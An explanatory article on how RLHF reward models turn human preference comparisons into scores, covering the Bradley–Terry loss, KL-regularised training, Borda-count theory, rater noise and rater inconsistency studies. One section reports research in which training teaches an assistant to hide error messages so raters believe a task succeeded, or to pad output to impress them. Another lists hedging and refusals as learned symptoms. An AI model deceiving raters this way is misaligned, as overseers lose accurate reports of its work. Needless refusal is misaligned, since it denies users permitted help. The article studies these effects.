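# What reward models trained on human preferences measure, and how preference relates to quality

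## How human choices become a training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, which is higher when people would be more likely to choose that reply over another. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. They collect people's choices between replies, fit the reward model to those choices, and then adjust a language model until it writes replies with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's modern form to 2017 experiments in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to make its InstructGPT model follow instructions, then applied nearly the same method to ChatGPT. Anthropic, Meta and others also adopted it.

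One comparison can illustrate every stage. Someone at a departure gate writes that they are panicking and asks whether a twin-engine airliner can keep flying if one engine fails. One reply says matter-of-factly that these aircraft can fly and land on a single engine. The other first says that the fear is common and that waiting at the gate is the worst part, then gives the same fact. A rater (anyone who compares or scores model replies) sees both and has to pick one.

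Lambert uses a similar case, a user panicking about a presentation, to illustrate why he thinks preference training mostly changes style and other subtle things that people like but find hard to specify.

### From a prompt to a recorded choice

The two replies come from a language model that has already had two rounds of training. It first learned to continue text, mostly from the web, and then learned from example answers to respond to a question instead of extending it. This second round is called instruction fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples in this round, then 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

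The person who writes a prompt may also judge the replies. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early Anthropic interface in which the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate answers, acting as both user and judge. A contractor who invents a situation, such as being a frightened traveller, presumably doesn't feel what a real user in that situation would feel. Lambert considers it an open question whether the prompt's author should also judge the replies. One reason to separate the jobs is to avoid sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy).

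Next the model generates several replies to the same prompt, which differ because generation involves chance. Developers generally want these replies to come from the model they are training, or a near relative, because models write differently and comparisons of another model's replies transfer less well. Raters can choose only from what the model produces, so they can't pick a warm reply if it never writes one. A comparison needs at least two replies, but InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Because those pairs overlap heavily, OpenAI handled all the pairs from one prompt as a group to keep the reward model from overfitting to that prompt.

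Raters also follow written instructions agreed between the company buying the data and the vendor supplying it. These are often long and spell out priorities and awkward cases. An instruction to prefer the shortest correct answer would lead raters to choose the cool reply in the airliner comparison, while an instruction to consider the user's state of mind would probably lead them to choose the other. In both cases, the choice would partly reflect the instruction. Lambert estimates that a smaller data contract costs around $500,000, with deliveries in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks.

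Raters often record their preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one reply. Before training, developers usually discard most of this detail and keep only which reply won. Meta kept some of it for Llama 2, requiring a wider gap in score where raters had marked a stronger preference, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Ordinary users also supply choices when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side or when they vote on Arena, a site for comparing anonymous models. A thumbs-up on a single reply differs from these choices because it involves no comparison.

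The preference data records a prompt, the reply the rater chose and the reply they rejected, but not the reason for the choice.

### Fitting the score

To turn wins and losses into numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, every reply has a hidden strength, and the chance that it beats a rival equals its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

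P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is a probability, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A is the warm reply. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

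The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change the result, and a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices do not establish how scores for different prompts compare. If the reply to the traveller scores 3.1 and a reply to a question about tax scores 2.4, the traveller did not necessarily get the better answer.

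The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small addition. Developers take the instruction-tuned model and attach a layer that converts its internal state at the end of the reply into a single number. They then train the whole thing to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

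The prompt is x, the chosen reply is y⁺ and the rejected reply is y⁻; log is the natural logarithm. When the reward model scores both replies equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the loss is largest when the model confidently favors the rejected reply. If 100 raters saw the airliner pair and 73 chose the warm reply, the loss would be lowest with the warm reply scored almost exactly 1 point higher. In practice, few pairs get close to 100 ratings, so the reward model has to combine evidence from thousands of different comparisons, and it learns whichever features of the text help predict which reply raters choose.

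Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, each reply has a single underlying strength, and the choices of the other 27 raters are noise around it. That interpretation fits poorly if those raters simply wanted something different from a reply.

### Training on the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each round, it writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. Each score applies to the whole reply, so if the warm answer to the traveller scores high, the score doesn't show how much is due to the sympathy and how much to the fact about engines.

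The score is a stand-in for what developers want, and a policy that chases it too hard can run into overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the replies get worse by some outside standard. So the usual objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the replies y that the policy writes to prompts x. The policy is π, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The developers set the number β. The larger it is, the less the policy moves away from π₀ to raise its score.

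This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best possible policy gives each reply the probability

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of writing reply y to prompt x, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shows how a leaning among raters can harden into a habit. Imagine that the starting model writes only our two replies, each half the time, and that the warm one leads by 1 point. With β at 1, the trained policy writes the warm reply 73% of the time, the same share as the raters who chose it. At 0.5 the figure is 88%. At 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%, and the cool reply, which more than a quarter of raters preferred, has all but vanished. Real training only approximates this solution, and real models have vastly more than two replies available, but the direction is the same.

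Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The language model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The extra computation happens at answering time, since every question needs N replies. Researchers often use the method as a baseline to compare training against. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring replies, the method becomes rejection sampling. Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model and updates the policy directly from the pairs of chosen and rejected replies. *Learning from Preferences*, a guide for developers from Thinking Machines, presents it as one of two main approaches.

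### What "better" can mean

Suppose the rater picked the warm reply to the traveller. The pipeline recorded only that choice, which is one of several things we could mean by calling the warm reply better.

Both replies in the example state the same true fact, so the rater's choice does not show whether either is correct. If the warm reply were changed to promise that engines never fail, it would be false, but a rater who did not know this or look it up could still choose it. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen reply only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes every reply shown is wrong.

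"Better" could also mean that the reply helped the user, but the rater doesn't see whether the traveller calmed down, boarded, or made a sensible decision. Or it could mean that the reply is clear, well organised and suitably kind, which a person can judge without knowing anything about aircraft.

Researchers who study measurement distinguish the construct, which is what a measurement is meant to capture, from the indicator, which is what gets recorded. Here the indicator is the rater's choice, and the construct depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted replies that help frightened people, the construct is how much a reply helps such a person. The rater's choice is evidence of that only so far as raters can recognise such help and choose accordingly. The usual vocabulary blurs construct and indicator. Lambert, for example, describes a reward model as estimating whether text is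 "of high quality" and explains this as being the chosen answer in a pair.

What a reward model measures depends more on the labels than on the mathematics. If the "chosen" reply in every pair is a correct solution to a problem and the "rejected" reply is an incorrect one, the same model, trained with the same loss and code, measures correctness instead of raters' taste. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) draw a related distinction in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems, where success is clearly defined by a reward such as low energy use, whereas human preferences shift over time and have no fixed optimum. The paper therefore treats the reward model as a target for optimisation and doesn't claim that it accurately represents human values.

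### Preference rewards in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, training a model after its initial training on web text mostly meant RLHF. By late 2026, RLHF is one of several components. Much of the recent growth has been in verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as running a unit test or comparing an output with a known answer. *PaperGym* (2026) calls them the dominant approach for training models to reason. Developers often use both methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, on about a million preference pairs and then on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1 popularised large-scale training on verifiable rewards, and its final training stage combined them with preference reward models.

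*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference reward models, which apply almost anywhere but are opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. A program could confirm that the reply to the traveller says yes, but it could not easily tell whether the reply was kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may well want to reward style or length as well as correctness.

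In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed using rubrics for tasks that lack a single unambiguous answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually specific to one prompt, and a language model grades the reply against each item. For the traveller's prompt, a rubric might require the reply to state that the aircraft can land on one engine and to acknowledge the fear. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a case in which combining rubrics with verifiable rewards outperformed either alone. Rubric criteria are easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but they are still only an indicator of quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy learns to pass the rubric, which is not the same as achieving what the rubric was written to approximate.

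The raters can also be language models. In Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, a language model chose between replies using written principles, and developers have since routinely used models to produce preference data. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI rater costs less than a cent. Companies still buy human comparisons, and many regard a good collection of them as an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

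## What the fitted score represents in theory

Suppose neutral replies win more comparisons than warm ones, and the fitted reward model scores the neutral replies higher. Quite different groups of raters could have produced that result. The three examples below show how, using invented numbers. Training on the score has a different effect in each example.

### Three ways for neutral replies to win

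Start with raters who like neutrality as well as correctness. A correct reply is worth 1.0 points to them, a neutral tone is worth 1.5, and the two add up. A correct reply in a warm tone then scores 1.0, while a wrong reply in a neutral tone scores 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong reply wins with probability

σ(1.5 − 1.0) = σ(0.5) = 0.62

Training makes the lead larger. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score / β), where β is the penalty weight. If the policy can write only these two replies, starts by writing each half the time, and is trained with β = 0.25, the odds on the wrong reply become exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4 to 1, so the policy writes it 88% of the time. If the raters had cared only about correctness, the same training would have produced the correct reply 98% of the time.

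Suppose the policy can also write a reply that is both correct and neutral, which scores 2.5. If all three replies are equally likely before training, their weights afterwards are exp(10), exp(6) and exp(4), so the correct neutral reply makes up 98% of the output, the wrong neutral one 1.8% and the correct warm one 0.2%. The taste for neutrality now reduces accuracy very little, since wrong replies would make up 0.9% of the output without it, and both error rates approach zero as the penalty shrinks. The taste does harm only where the policy has to give up correctness to satisfy it, as when a correct answer has to take a side.

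Neutral replies can also win most comparisons when no rater likes neutrality. Suppose that raters care only about correctness and can recognise it, and that neutral replies happen to be correct 70% of the time and warm ones 50%. The neutral reply alone is correct in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and the warm reply alone in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. In the remaining 50%, both replies are right or both are wrong, and raters choose at random. Neutral replies therefore win 35% + 25% = 60% of comparisons. If tone is the reward model's only input, the best fit scores neutral replies ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 higher than warm ones.

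With β at 0.25, training on that score raises the share of neutral replies from 50% to 84%. The effect on accuracy depends on how the policy makes this change. If it produces more of the neutral replies it already wrote, accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, because those replies are more often correct. If it learns to put the same content in a flatter tone, the score still rises but accuracy stays at 60%. A reward model that could also detect correctness would give tone no weight here, because raters split evenly between replies that are equally correct. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds approximate counterfactual examples to the training data to try to separate the causes of quality from features that merely accompany it.

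Finally, raters may disagree, and their choices do not record how strongly they feel. Suppose 55% of them slightly prefer the neutral reply, by 0.2 points, and 45% strongly prefer the warm one, by 2 points. On average, the warm reply leads by 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.79 points. But if each rater picks the reply they prefer, the neutral one wins 55% of comparisons and gets a fitted lead of 0.20. With β at 0.25, the trained policy then writes the neutral reply 69% of the time.

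This result depends on the raters choosing consistently. If each of them instead chooses with Bradley–Terry randomness around their own values, raters with a slight preference pick the neutral reply only 55% of the time, while those with a strong preference pick the warm one 88% of the time. The neutral reply's win rate falls to 36%, and the pooled score favors warmth. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, rely on the fact that choices reveal something about strength of preference only when they are noisy. Even noisy choices reveal less about it as preferences grow stronger, because the rate at which a rater picks the preferred reply levels off near 100%. If the majority preferred neutral by 3 points and the minority preferred warm by 10, neutral would win 52% of comparisons even though the average preference favored warm by 2.85 points.

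A developer who knows only that neutral replies win about 60% of the time can't tell which of these situations produced the figure.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the score becomes when raters' choices depend on hidden context. This is their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which criterion they applied, and random slips. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

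Their main theorem says that a reward model fitted with the usual loss ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. For a given prompt, the Borda count of a reply is its average chance of winning:

Borda(y) = average over rival replies z of P(y chosen over z)

The theorem holds when every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, the data is unlimited, and the reward model can give any reply any score. The loss must also include a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit. The theorem covers only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

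Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, moving any one reply's score up or down can't reduce the loss. This holds only if each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y chosen over z)

The left side increases with r(y), so the reply with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. In their version, some replies can also appear in more comparisons than others.

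With only two replies, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. With three or more, it can overrule the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people out of five rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting each person's preference in every pair, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green on the list, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

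Red wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule tends to favor what many people find acceptable, and critics have long complained that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that people love or hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "mediocrity promotion" and illustrates it with summaries. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The short and long summaries have the highest average value, 1.33 against 1, yet the medium one has the highest Borda count. With noisy raters, the medium summary beats each rival only 50.3% of the time. If raters always picked the summary they valued more,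 it would win 67% of the time.

If few raters object to neutral replies, those replies would benefit in the same way, even if hardly anyone liked them best. Whether real raters see neutral replies this way is an empirical question.

The Borda count of a reply also depends on the other replies that raters saw. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equally common types of user, where raising one reply's share of the comparison set from 2% to 4% changes which of the two other replies scores higher. This problem persists even with unlimited comparisons. Language models make it more likely by producing many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding a near-copy can substantially change the scores of other replies, along with a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others. To use the remedy, someone must first decide when two replies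 count as similar.

The Borda count is best read as the tendency of the loss itself, from which a particular dataset and model can depart. A real reward model can't give each reply an arbitrary score, because the same parameters produce every score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features can't reproduce the Borda ranking. Such a model can even score one reply below another when every rater preferred it, as Halpern and colleagues explain, because the parameters that fit the other comparisons best may get that pair wrong. Developers who replace several raters' choices with the majority's choice before fitting also get a different voting rule, which ranks replies by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by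 Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and others in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4% and the combined model in 25%. The combined model was trained without information about which criterion each rater had used, so its scores were a compromise that neither group of raters had expressed.

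They also tried a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. When they ranked replies by the low end of that range, one version scored the harmful answer higher in 13% of cases, with little change in its accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way penalises replies that divide raters, so it could increase the advantage of bland replies.

### Which errors average out

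Raters also make mistakes, but some kinds don't change how the fitted scores rank replies. Suppose raters press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons. A reply that should win 73% of the time then wins 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 68%, and its fitted lead shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8. It still scores higher, and more data makes that order more certain. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of each reply, the fitted scores rank the replies by their true average value. The proof needs a mild extra condition that ordinary noise, such as the bell curve, satisfies.

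The ranking can fail if the noise differs between replies. In one experiment, simulated raters compared options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its number to every rater. Each option from 0.8 up was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value was still its number. The option at 0.9 had a higher average value than the one at 0.79, but it won only half of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 won 89%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

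Errors that all raters share do not average out. If everyone overrates confident wording by half a point, the fitted score includes that half point, and hiring more raters makes the score more precise without removing the error. Psychologists have documented many such tendencies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, anchoring (being swayed by a starting figure) and loss aversion among the ways people systematically depart from the assumptions of the usual choice models. Asking raters the same question twice reveals random errors but usually not shared ones, which tend to produce the same answer both times.

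To model the shared bias and subtract it, developers need some basis besides people's choices for deciding what counts as an error. A person who wants warm replies but has a bias toward neutral ones can make exactly the same choices as a person who wants neutral ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even favoring simpler explanations doesn't settle such cases.

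### What comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in general. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and whether that matters depends on how the reward will be used.

The simplest ambiguity in chat data is that the scores for each prompt are determined only up to a constant. Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so adding a number c(x) to every score for prompt x changes none of the predicted choices. It doesn't change the best policy either, because each reply's weight and the total used to normalize the weights are both multiplied by exp(c(x) / β), which cancels. The constant becomes a problem when developers compare scores across prompts, for example by discarding every reply that scores below 2.

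Comparisons also measure differences in value only relative to the noise in raters' choices. If the values raters place on two responses were twice as far apart and their choices twice as noisy, the win rates would be identical. A wide gap in score means that raters agreed on which response was better, but the difference between the responses may still be trivial.

When raters disagree, comparisons generally can't reveal the average value they place on a reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the correct order of the averages from such data. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a 50% win rate, which could come from people who are all indifferent or from two equal camps with strong and opposite preferences. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, but two per person can under some assumptions about how preferences vary.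 The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong their preference is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that developers need rankings of at least three replies to identify different types of rater. Preference datasets that keep only anonymous pairs omit this information.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce users' average utility. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices, and ask how well a model trained for that user serves the real ones on average. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Suppose each person values replies between 0 and 1, and someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If each person contributes one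 comparison, then for any training method there is some population where distortion is at least 2.5, so users get at most 40% of the achievable average utility. This lower bound rises as choices become more consistent. The bound for RLHF is about twice as high even with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and with the penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially as choices become more consistent. Actual losses could be much smaller than these worst cases.

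Some patterns of choice don't fit a single score. A majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each rater has a consistent ranking. Any set of scores must then contradict at least one of these majority preferences. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by training a policy without a score, so that its replies do as well as possible in comparisons with those of any other policy. When no reply beats all the others, the policy may mix several. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

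### When raters cannot check the facts

In the example where neutral replies were right more often, raters could recognise a correct answer, but often they can't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to expected value. Suppose this rater values a true reply at 5 points more than a false one, and believes that neutral replies are true 80% of the time and warm ones 60%. The expected values are then 4 for the neutral reply and 3 for the warm one, so the rater prefers the neutral reply 73% of the time, whether or not it is true.

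Lang and colleagues proved that standard RLHF with unlimited data then favors whichever policy looks best to the rater. If that policy is worse than the truly best one, it must make raters overestimate its results more often (deceptive inflation), sacrifice some performance to make a good impression (overjustification), or both. In their main example, an AI assistant installing software can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error assumes the installation worked, so the assistant learns to hide errors. In another example, the assistant clutters the output with overly detailed logs. A chatbot might similarly invent a precise-sounding figure or add a long list of reassurances that the user didn't need.

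The analysis treats the rater's beliefs as fixed. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give accurate feedback on average, even without seeing anything. The problem arises because real raters don't meet these conditions. If neutral replies are correct more often, a rater who can't check the facts can sensibly choose them. Training then rewards neutrality whether or not the content is correct, and the rater's belief that neutral replies are more often correct can become outdated. Developers who know what raters believe can sometimes correct for it and recover the true values up to a constant. Lang and colleagues found that in other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback developers collect.

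### Rival models of how people choose

So far, we have assumed that a rater's choice depends on the value of the reply in front of them. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for tasks with several steps. In the standard model, raters compare segments of behavior by their partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within each segment. In the rival model, they compare segments by regret, which is how far each step falls short of the best available decision. In one of the paper's examples, two segments each take two steps with a reward of −1 per step, but one moves toward the goal and the other away from it. The partial returns are equal, so under the standard model raters would split evenly. Under the regret model, they would prefer the segment that moves toward the goal, as most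 readers probably would.

Regret is the negative of a quantity called the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

In a conversation, s is everything said so far and a is the next reply. V*(s) is the value of continuing as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the value of giving reply a and then continuing as well as possible. The best reply has an advantage of 0 and every worse reply has a negative one. If raters judge replies by their advantage, a high score doesn't mean a reply is valuable in itself. A warm reply to the frightened traveller could score highly because it encourages them to say what is really worrying them.

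*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and that the assumed model of choice affected how well the learned reward worked. That paper left deep learning for future work, and the 2024 experiments used simulated preferences in small grid worlds, so neither tested chatbot raters directly. The two models imply the same choices when two predictable segments start from the same point and both end the task, so the difference should matter mainly when raters expect a conversation to continue.

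Knox and colleagues showed that if people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by partial return, the developers learn an approximation of the advantage and mistake it for a reward. If they learned the advantage perfectly, the best policies would remain the same. Estimation errors worsen performance, though not catastrophically if the data includes certain adjustments for tasks of varying length. This may help explain why RLHF works despite a doubtful model of choice. It also helps justify a common shortcut in chatbot training, optimising each reply without counting rewards from later turns. The shortcut is arbitrary if the score is a reward but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already takes the future into account.

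Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a model that departs further from the usual one. In their model, people first judge the options by separate values, such as honesty and kindness, then weigh those values against each other where they can before deciding. Sometimes they cannot weigh them and so have no preference, but a rating form with no option for a tie would still record one.

### Whether preference is the standard or only evidence

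Whether an aircraft can fly on one engine doesn't depend on which answer raters prefer. For questions like that, preference is at most evidence of quality, and it is weak evidence when raters can't check the answer. Other questions have no answer apart from what people like. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and says that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. For a poem written to please one reader, "better" plausibly just means that the reader prefers it.

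Tone is partly a matter of fact, such as whether a warm reply calms a frightened traveller, and partly a matter of taste, such as whether the traveller enjoys being addressed that way. The taste that counts is the traveller's, so even if preference constitutes quality in matters of taste, a paid rater's preference is only evidence of the traveller's.

There are still good reasons to rely on preferences. People can often recognise a good reply without being able to write one or say what makes it good. Halpern and colleagues note that such judgments draw on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that are practically impossible to write down as a formula. A theoretical argument for using preferences comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose an AI system and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share beliefs, and the system prefers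 one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

The theorem offers less support for RLHF than it seems to. Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences RLHF collects, which shift over time, depend on framing and can form cycles. Even if the axioms did hold, Harsanyi's argument supports adding up people's utilities. Those utilities can't generally be recovered from pairwise choices, and the Borda count is not their sum.

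*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the target is a standard for what makes a good assistant, not raters' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters are seldom asked what they personally like. Raters are instructed to judge how helpful, harmless or truthful a reply is, which the paper calls making "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A model can learn an approximation of the standard from their choices. The paper gives the example of raters who are insensitive to certain forms of discrimination. If most of them see nothing wrong with a demeaning reply, pooling their votes will not make it harmless, and developers may do better to consult the people it affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings, such as help with math homework, where people know how to trade correctness against length, but they object to treating it as a measure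 of what is good for someone in general.

Someone still has to choose the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate it, but people disagree about standards as well as replies. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing the principles for Constitutional AI also means combining people's preferences, and that someone has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) holds that any objective trained on preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, so no such objective is neutral between values. A defender of preferences could appeal to what people would choose if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard that as a partial solution, since it leaves open what to do when someone's values change for reasons other than learning something new.

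People who treat preference as the standard of quality and people who treat it only as evidence of quality could fit the same reward model to the same comparisons, but they would disagree about what counts as a mistake. An example is the raters who gave 1.5 points for neutrality and 1.0 for correctness. If preference is the standard, an assistant that gives them wrong but neutral replies serves them well, as long as they knew the replies were wrong, but if preference is only evidence, the assistant has failed unless a good assistant should put neutrality ahead of correctness. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that preference modelling covers more than output quality, including whether a model refuses requests that its developer doesn't want it to answer. Some of what a reward model learns is therefore a company's policy on what its product should do.

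Neither view makes the reward model's score the standard, because the score only estimates which reply raters would choose. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models typically predict at most 60–75% of choices in data held back from training. They call the wider problem objective mismatch, meaning that developers train the reward model to predict choices but then use it as if a higher score meant a better chatbot. In their account, the reward model scores phrases that don't help the user too highly, and the policy learns to produce them. They list hedging, self-doubt and refusals among the symptoms ChatGPT showed.

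## What repeated and itemised ratings reveal about raters

Most preference datasets record each rater's verdict on a pair of replies only once. A single verdict can't show whether the rater would make the same choice a week later, why they made it, or whether they had an opinion at all. A few studies have asked raters for more, such as a second score for the same item, a checklist of errors or a written reason.

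### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For each rater, they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

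By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In a wider sweep of PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of nearly 44,000 pairs were inconsistent.

These rates overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and a rater who sees two different replies has good reason to score them differently. The wider sweep also matched prompts, so it may contain many more pairs with different replies. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed in ways that ought to affect a harm score, such as how graphically they described cruelty to a cat. Ghafouri and colleagues also give a stricter rate of 11.6%, which counts only gaps of more than 30 points between prompts that meant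 the same thing and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between prompts that did not.

The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers selected cases with a large change, so these 44 can't show how often raters change their scores.

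### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories, each of which calls for a different response from developers.

| Category | What happened | Cases | Example scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference but had to answer | 25 | Greeting: 10, 50, 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
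| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | Neutral answer about Kanye West: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | Reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view that had not fully settled | 1 | Reply agreeing with a political statement: 63, 85 | Use it for training |

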